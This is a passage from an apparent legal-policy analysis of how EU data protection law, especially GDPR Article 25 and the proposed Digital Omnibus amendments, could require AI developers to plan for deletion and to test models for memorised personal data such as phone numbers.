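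Defenders of filters can reply that the main concern of data protection law is what others learn about Anna and do with it. A phone number that nobody can obtain does her little harm, wherever it is stored. They can add that removing a search result is itself a kind of output filter, since the underlying page stays online. Bogen and colleagues point to a 2019 ruling in which the Court of Justice told Google to suppress results but did not necessarily require it to delete the information from storage. Google did not have to suppress the results worldwide, but it had to remove the links from its versions for EU countries and at least seriously discourage people there from reaching them by other means.

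The reply is right that the law does not always require physical deletion. But it goes too far if it treats storage as harmless, because the GDPR counts storage as processing, and Article 17 gives a right to erasure rather than concealment. It also omits the stronger part of Privacy World's argument, which is about verification. Anna can search for her name and see whether the link appears. To check a model, she would have to try every possible wording, because a filter that blocks a direct question may fail when someone asks for a poem about the forum's members.

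How much this matters depends on who holds the weights. If only the developer has them, and it tests its filter with thousands of varied prompts, the filter may in practice protect Anna almost as well as removing a search result would. An authority could repeat the test with its own prompts. If the weights are public, a filter protects Anna only from people who choose to use it, so calling it a remedy would be misleading.

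### Deleting the whole model

A data-protection authority that cannot get one person's data out of a model may order the developer to delete the model. The EDPB's Opinion on AI models lists the measures an authority can take when a developer has trained a model without a legal basis, including a fine, a temporary limit on processing, and erasure of the unlawfully processed part of the dataset. If partial erasure is impossible, the authority may order the developer to erase the whole dataset, the model or both.

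Any such order must be proportionate. The authority should consider the risks to people, the gravity of the breach, the volume of personal data, and whether the measure is technically and financially feasible. It may also consider whether the developer could remedy the breach by retraining the model. Deleting a frontier model would hardly be proportionate over one phone number, but it might be if the training corpus was built largely from patient forums.

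Companies that had no part in the training can also face consequences. If the insurer runs a model that still contains personal data, an authority may ask whether it checked where the data came from and whether a regulator or court had already found a breach. If one had, the insurer could not claim that it didn't know. The check must be more thorough when the risk is higher. National law can be stricter, and the Opinion cites an Italian provision that bars anyone from using data processed in breach of data protection rules.

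The Opinion covers only training without a legal basis, so an authority would have little guidance if it wanted a model deleted solely because the developer had ignored Article 25.

The United States has more experience with this remedy, which American lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement. In 2021 a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settlement required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete facial recognition models it had developed with its users' photos. In 2022 the weight-loss company WW agreed to destroy algorithms built on data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' permission. These orders take away what the company gained from the data, which a fine may not do.

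Both cases involved specialised systems built on data from the companies' own customers. Deleting a frontier model would affect everyone who relies on it, most of whom had nothing to do with the breach, and would not remove copies that others had downloaded. The threat of deletion may still be useful before training, because a developer that could lose the whole model has a strong reason to leave out doubtful sources.

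### Planning for deletion before training

Most of these remedies depend on decisions made before or during training. A developer cannot shard a finished model, restart from a copy of the weights it never saved, or retrain on a corpus it has thrown away. In the Deutsche Wohnen case, Berlin's authority objected to an archive built with no means of deletion. A design duty for AI could similarly require developers to plan, before training begins, how they would delete a person's data.

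The main argument against such a requirement is that there is no good way to erase a person's data from a trained model. A developer might confidently document an unlearning method that would fail the first relearning test, and an authority might accept it. Requiring every model to allow exact deletion would avoid this problem, but it would effectively ban frontier models as developers now build them. Planning for erasure also creates a privacy risk, because a developer that keeps its corpus for retraining also keeps Anna's diagnosis.

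Current methods allow a more modest plan. Shrishak describes retiring models at intervals and training their replacements without the data people have asked the developer to erase. He combines this with differential privacy, but frontier developers, who replace their models often, could adopt the schedule alone. The developer would filter Anna's number at once, delete her line from the corpus, leave it out of the next model and withdraw the old one by a fixed date. It also could not build the next model from the old weights, because a continually updated model depends on all its earlier training data, as Grasshoff and colleagues point out.

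The plan could also reduce the number of requests that arrive after training. The EDPB's Opinion suggests leaving a reasonable period between collecting a dataset and using it, so that people can exercise their rights before the model is trained on their data.

An authority could check each of these steps without inspecting the weights. It could test the filter, search the new corpus for Anna's line and see whether the old model was still available after its retirement date. The wait would often exceed the GDPR's deadline, so lawmakers would have to decide whether a filter is acceptable in the meantime. That seems a reasonable compromise for a hosted model, but it doesn't work for published weights, which no developer can withdraw. A developer that intends to publish weights should therefore have to show before release that the model does not output details like Anna's.

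## Writing a design duty for AI developers into law

A data protection authority could read Article 25 as requiring developers to plan for deletion and to test for memorisation, but no EU law expressly requires either. The EU is now amending both the GDPR and the AI Act. So far, lawmakers have argued more about whether developers may train on personal data than about how developers must protect it.

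### What the AI Act requires

The EU AI Act of 2024 regulates AI mainly as a product, so most of its duties fall on companies that put systems or models on the European market. Article 10 covers the training data of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The developer must record where the data came from and, for personal data, why they were originally collected. It must also check the data for gaps and bias. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy*).

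Article 53 matters more to frontier developers because it covers general-purpose models. The developer must document the type and origin of its training data and how it selected and cleaned the data, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Under the European Commission's template, the summary must list the top 10% of scraped domains by volume of content. A small patient forum could easily fall outside that list. Even if the forum were listed, Anna would not learn whether the developer had masked her phone number.

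Developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with Article 53. Signatories commit to obeying robots.txt. The code's documentation form has a field for any methods they use to detect unsuitable sources, including unlawfully processed personal data, but the code sets no minimum for how well those methods must work.

The AI Act leaves the GDPR in force, so the GDPR still determines whether a developer may copy Anna's line and what she can do about it. The AI Act largely exempts research, testing and development done before a product reaches the market. Developers choose which sites to crawl during that period, when Article 25 already binds them if the GDPR applies.

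Douwe Korff, an emeritus professor of international law, criticises this exemption in an October 2026 paper for the Swedish firm Lawgent. According to Lawgent's *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026), he finds no justification for exempting commercial testing before release, including that of general-purpose models. He also argues that Article 10's exceptions for sensitive data weaken the GDPR's protection where people need it most.

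These exceptions let developers use sensitive data to look for bias, such as whether a hiring tool rejects disabled applicants more often. CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), a think-tank study, supports a new Article 4a that extends the permission to all AI systems, because bias also occurs outside high-risk uses. Korff and CERRE disagree about how far to trust developers to be the first to judge whether using the data is strictly necessary. A design duty could narrow this disagreement by requiring developers to keep bias-testing data separate from the training corpus and delete it after the tests.

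### The proposed Article 88c

The Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus in November 2025. The part that postponed the high-risk rules is already law and was signed on 8 July 2026, according to Matheson's *The AI Digital Omnibus* (2026). The part that would amend the GDPR is still under negotiation.

The Commission's draft included a new Article 88c, under which developers could rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, describes the attached conditions as a "non-exhaustive list of technical and organisational measures and safeguards". Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development* lists data minimisation, transparency and an "unconditional right to object" among them. The Commission also wanted developers to guard against disclosure of personal data that remained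 in a model, and this was the only one of these safeguards aimed specifically at the weights.

Cyprus, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2026, removed the article in April. It argued in its explanatory note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), that authorities already accept legitimate interest as a legal basis for AI, so the article "does not bring any added value or further legal certainty". CNIL's *Relying on the legal basis of legitimate interests* (2026) supports the premise, since the French authority expects most private developers to use this basis. According to the conference slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, the EDPB and the EDPS had also considered the article unnecessary, but wanted clearer rules on the balancing test and the right to object if lawmakers kept it.

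The Presidency also argued that a rule for one technology would damage the GDPR's technological neutrality, and that an unconditional right to object might be technically hard to implement. Both arguments bear on any AI-specific design duty. The right is hard to implement once the developer has trained the model, but before the crawl, the developer only has to add an address to an exclusion list. Lawmakers could have made the right unconditional before training and kept the ordinary balancing test afterwards.

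In June the Presidency added, in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), that the proposed safeguards "largely restate or further specify" existing duties. This understates the change to the right to object. Under Article 88c, Anna could have kept her line out of a corpus without giving the company the reasons that Article 21 requires, such as her illness.

### The Council's Article 88bis

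Ireland took over the Presidency in July and brought the provision back as Article 88bis. The member states approved it on 21 October 2026 as part of their negotiating position. The table compares the two versions, using Cornelißen's summary of the Council text in *Daten-Omnibus* (2026).

| Subject | Commission, November 2025 | Council, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Legitimate interest, with a balancing test | The same |
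| Objection | "Unconditional right to object" | The existing right under Article 21 |
| Other safeguards | An open list, including minimisation and transparency | A general requirement of safeguards, whatever the legal basis |
| Special category data | An exception where removal is not feasible | An exception for incidental leftovers only, with a duty to delete any that the developer finds |
| Definition of personal data | Narrower | Unchanged, with a new Article 25a on pseudonymised data |

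noyb called the result a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. It objects that the Council has merely added references to Article 21 and to Article 24, the controller's general duty to take suitable measures, both of which would apply anyway. On this view, Article 88bis requires no material safeguard of its own. The Council's account, as White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, quotes it, is that the text adds "clarifications on the lawful ground" and on the "need to maintain appropriate safeguards".

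These accounts disagree less than they seem to, because clarifying existing duties does not add a safeguard. noyb is therefore right about the main point, but it goes too far in saying that training would automatically be lawful. Cornelißen explains that the developer must still weigh its interests against those of the people concerned. Naming AI training in the law could still influence how an authority weighs those interests. ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), a statement by Europe's teaching unions on a leaked draft, warns of a presumption that AI processing has high social value.

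The Council's exception for special category data would change more. A developer that cannot technically delete someone's diagnosis would have to keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. A draft from May 2026 gave "re-engineering the AI system or model" as an example of disproportionate effort, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*. If the final text keeps that example, a developer could lawfully filter the model's outputs instead of removing Anna's diagnosis from the weights. The exception would still not cover a developer that deliberately crawled a patient forum.

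Article 25a could narrow the design duty, because pseudonymised data would not count as personal data for a recipient who cannot identify the people in them. A data broker might replace the names in a set of forum posts and sell the posts to a developer, which could then claim that Article 25 did not apply to its corpus. That claim should fail if anyone can find the original posts by searching for their wording. Korff welcomed the withdrawal of the Commission's narrower definition but warns that attempts to revive it continue.

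None of this is law yet. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, after which the institutions will negotiate a final text. According to Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026), the groups in Parliament were still far apart in early October.

### An open standard

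Lawmakers who wanted a specific design duty for AI could copy the form of Article 25, setting an aim and letting developers choose the measures. Because the duty would refer to the state of the art, it would keep up with new techniques without amendment. A supervisory authority would check compliance, but it would need engineers who could challenge the developer's choices.

Its weakness is that the developer picks its own indicator of success. A developer whose filter behaved like the Japanese classifiers for sensitive text could truthfully report the high score from the first test and leave the authority to find out how much worse the filter did on ordinary web pages.

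The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 keeps the open wording of Article 25 but adds a more specific duty for online services that children are likely to use, which must consider children's particular need for protection. A similar clause for AI could require every developer to assess the risk of memorisation, though it would not set how well the developer must control that risk.

### A list of required measures

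A law could instead prescribe measures, such as excluding member directories and patient forums, masking phone numbers, removing repeated passages, and deleting the raw crawl by a fixed date. An inspector or a hired auditor could check most of these against the developer's files, with much less room for argument.

A developer could comply by using the weakest version of each measure. For example, a phone-number filter that detects only ten-digit numbers would leave 555 0142 in the corpus. The law could prevent this by requiring a filter to meet a standard on an independent sample, such as finding 97% of private phone numbers, without specifying the software.

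Lists also go out of date. Legislators could move the details into guidance that regulators revise every year, but this would reduce accountability. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticized an earlier Council draft for moving much of the reform into recitals and EDPB guidance while the EDPB's own mandate grew. Guidance is also less binding than law, so a developer could contest it in court for years.

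### A limit on what the model discloses

The most demanding option is to require a measured outcome, with a numerical threshold for what counts as an "insignificant" likelihood of extraction in the EDPB's test for anonymous models.

Suppose a law allowed a model to reproduce at most 1 in 10,000 of the private phone numbers in its corpus. An inspector draws 100,000 of these numbers at random, each seven digits long, leaving out any that the surrounding text gives away. The inspector then gives the model the text before each number and counts an exact completion as a disclosure. Blind guessing would produce about 0.01 disclosures in the whole test, so almost any disclosure points to memorisation.

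The model would pass with four or fewer disclosures in the test. The limit corresponds to ten, but the threshold has to be lower because a sample can understate the true rate. With four disclosures, the inspector can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 9.2 in 100,000, but with five, that upper bound rises to about 10.5, which exceeds the limit.

The authority would need access to the corpus and the model. It would have to keep its sample secret, or the developer could train the model to refuse those particular questions. It should also test the weights without the output filter.

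A rate has a less obvious flaw: the developer can lower it by collecting more people's data. If a model reproduces 100 of the 1 million phone numbers in its corpus, the rate is 1 in 10,000. Adding another million numbers that the model does not memorise halves the rate without making anyone safer. The law should therefore also limit the estimated number of people affected:

people affected = phone numbers left in the corpus × disclosure rate

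The limit could stay the same for years, but the test would need updating because someone may find an attack that recovers more numbers than today's prompts do. A fixed limit also gives a developer no reason to improve its model once it passes, even though Anna's number may be among the few that the model still gives out.

A list of prohibited data suits the training corpus best, because an inspector can search the corpus for it. A measured limit suits the model's weights, because an inspector can observe only the model's outputs. The law should also keep an open-ended standard, so that passing the test does not excuse a developer who ignores a danger it does not cover, such as a model that reveals diagnoses when the test checks only for phone numbers.

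### Article 25 as a checklist for training

The table turns each element of Article 25 into a requirement that an authority could enforce.

| Element of Article 25 | Requirement on the training pipeline | Evidence for an inspector |
|---|---|---|
| When determining the means | Settle sources, filters, training method and deletion plan before the crawl | Dated decisions and the version history of the crawler's settings |
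| During processing | Retest after each new crawl and each round of fine-tuning | Test logs, including failures and the changes that followed |
| Appropriate measures | Combine site exclusions, identifier filters, a classifier for sensitive text and deduplication | The code, run in front of the inspector on pages the inspector supplies |
| Effectiveness | Measure what the filters miss and what the model discloses | A sample marked by independent staff, and the raw test results |
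| State of the art | Review better methods before each major run | Trials on small models, with reasons for rejecting a method |
| Cost | Compare the cost of a safeguard with that of the whole run | Computing records and benchmark scores with and without it |
| Nature, scope, context and purposes | Classify sources by sensitivity and by what their users would expect | The list of domains, with a random sample checked by hand |
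| Risks to people | Estimate how many people the model could expose, and how badly | The calculation and its inputs |
| Default: amount and extent | Skip directories unless someone justifies including them, and bar staff from compiling profiles | A planted test page, and logs of corpus searches |
| Default: storage | Delete raw pages on schedule, keeping only addresses and hashes | An attempt to retrieve pages after their deletion date |
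| Default: accessibility | Test for private contact details before any release | The inspector's own prompts, with and without the output filter |
| Certification | Certify the process for one model family and a limited period | The certificate's scope and the assessor's working papers |

A well-run company already has much of this evidence, since its engineers keep version histories and training logs for their own purposes. The marked samples, small-model trials and disclosure tests would be new work for many developers.

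### One developer before a training run

Suppose a developer with its European headquarters in Dublin plans to train a model on 2 billion web pages. Three months before the crawl, it publishes the domains it intends to visit and a deadline for objections. It excludes patient forums and member directories. The authority puts up a test page, asks the developer to exclude it, and later searches the corpus to check that it was left out.

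Anna's forum is on the exclusion list, but someone has copied its contact list into a personal blog, which the crawler collects. Her protection now depends on the filters, and the first version looks only for ten-digit numbers. The authority's marked sample shows that this version misses nearly all shorter numbers, so the developer widens the pattern before training anything.

Suppose 2% of the pages, or 40 million, each contain one private phone number. The improved filter finds 97% of the numbers and leaves 1.2 million. The developer trains a small pilot model, which reproduces 1 in 5,000 of the numbers in a test sample. At that rate, the full model would disclose about 240 people's numbers. The developer then removes repeated passages and leaves some tokens out of the training loss. A second pilot reproduces 1 in 40,000, which lowers the estimate to 30 people.

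The estimate could still be too low, because larger models tend to memorise more. The developer therefore records in advance that, if the finished model memorises more than estimated, it will keep the model on its own servers behind a filter, withhold the weights and leave the affected text out of the next corpus. It also plants several thousand invented phone numbers in the corpus so that the authority can later test the full model without handling real people's details.

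The authority has to decide whether 30 disclosures are acceptable. It might reasonably allow them if they are business numbers, but not if each number appears beside a diagnosis. In the second case, the developer would run a classifier for sensitive text over the 1.2 million remaining pages, a small task compared with screening the whole corpus. If a high risk remained after that, the developer would have to consult the authority formally before training.

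### Cost and competitiveness

The strongest practical objection is that European developers would have to pay for these tests while their rivals elsewhere would not. In the *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026), a group of industry associations urged governments in September to restore Article 88c and called its removal one of the most consequential changes to the proposal. Denmark's government complained in the Council of the EU's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026) that, without the article, it was hard to see any real simplification for AI. CERRE also thinks legal uncertainty has held back European AI.

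These are arguments for certainty about the legal basis, and a design duty need not conflict with them. A developer that knows in advance which test it must pass has more certainty than one told to take "appropriate" measures. ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* concludes that Article 88c "clarifies, but it does not transform", which suggests restoring the article would have saved developers little money.

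In *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, Berjon disputes that looser rules would help European companies. He argues that new legal bases for AI training favour large foreign companies that already hold the most data and can afford the lawyers to exploit unclear rules. He cites the Commission's own estimate that all its simplification packages together would save less than €12 billion a year, or about 0.07% of EU GDP. That figure covers administrative savings across many laws, so it does not show what a design duty would cost.

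Berjon's argument also applies to this duty, because marking samples and training pilot models cost a start-up about as much as they cost Google. A strict duty could therefore entrench the largest developers. Authorities could reduce this effect by publishing shared filters and test tools, and by asking less of a developer with a small, narrow corpus. Rudl reports that the Council wants the Commission to study whether the rules are proportionate for smaller companies.

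Kitson describes a survey in which 64% of 114 senior compliance staff in Irish financial services opposed letting companies use personal data for AI without consent, while 20% supported it. Some people who would benefit from less paperwork therefore still object to the change. The survey is weak evidence of AI developers' views, since they were not the group surveyed.

### Developers outside the EU

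Any foreign developer could repeat OpenAI's argument that the GDPR did not apply to the training it did before launch. Lawmakers could avoid that dispute by applying the duty to the sale of a model as well as its training. A company that wanted to offer a model in the EU would then have to show how it had collected and filtered the training data, wherever it did so.

The AI Act offers a precedent for covering developers outside the EU. Article 53 applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, and a company based outside the EU must appoint a representative within it. A recital adds that the copyright duties should apply wherever the training took place.

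Such a rule cannot undo the training once a foreign developer has used Anna's line from the forum. It can improve the developer's next corpus, because the developer will want to sell the next model too. It would have little effect on a company that ignored European law and published its weights.

### Models with published weights

Supporters of open models object that a strict test before release would push developers to keep their weights secret. This would hurt privacy research, which depends on open models such as Pythia.

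The AI Act exempts open models from some documentation duties, unless they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. That relief is reasonable for paperwork, but it should not extend to safeguards against leaking memorised personal data such as phone numbers, because an open developer can never add a filter to the copies that others run. A fair compromise would be a trial period in which the developer offers the model only through its own service while the authority and independent researchers attack it. The developer could publish the weights only if the model passed.

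The Council's text may also restrict publication more than the Council intended. If a developer knows that a model has retained someone's diagnosis and cannot delete it, the developer must keep the diagnosis from third parties. Publishing the weights would make it available to them. Parliament could state this restriction explicitly, so that developers do not learn of it from an authority after release.

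### Duties that stop at the controller

The Council's April draft would extend Article 25 to companies that host a model on someone else's behalf by making "the controller and processor" responsible for both the design and default duties. It would also tie risk assessment to official lists of high-risk processing, so adding large-scale scraping to such a list would strengthen the duty. In June, the Presidency was still proposing the extension to processors.

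This would clearly help the insurer with a hosted customer-service assistant, because the model's developer would owe its own design duty for the service it provides. The insurer would no longer have to rely on its bargaining power to obtain safeguards. The Presidency considered that the controller would still be solely responsible for deciding the purposes and means.

The change would not help an insurer that downloads published weights, because the developer would not be the insurer's processor. Only a duty on producers would cover this case, and lawmakers could limit it to companies that release general-purpose models. The duty could be modest, requiring those companies to disclose the memorisation tests, warn users of known leaks and supply a filter with the weights.

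### Compliance on paper

Any of these duties could lead a developer to keep good records without changing its model. Certification does not remove this risk. ISO 31700, a 2023 international standard on privacy by design for consumer products, covers how a company should manage privacy from a product's design to its disposal. An assessor can confirm that a developer has a procedure for testing its filters without learning whether the filters work well.

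South Korea's privacy regulator can agree a compliance plan with a company before a product launches, and it does not penalise the company for matters the plan covers if the company carries it out. This gives developers a much stronger reason to approach the regulator than the DPC's voluntary reviews do in Ireland. But if a measure in the plan is weak, the people whose data leak bear the consequences. A certificate under Article 25(3), by contrast, gives a company no immunity from penalties.

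Paper records have some value, as the Garante's case over OpenAI's undated assessment showed. They are more useful when someone else can prove them wrong, so an authority should choose some of the test samples itself, inspect without notice and ask to see failed tests as well as successful ones. A certificate for a training process should expire when the developer changes its data sources or training method. Otherwise a developer could earn it with a small, carefully filtered corpus and keep it after adding data crawled from across the web.
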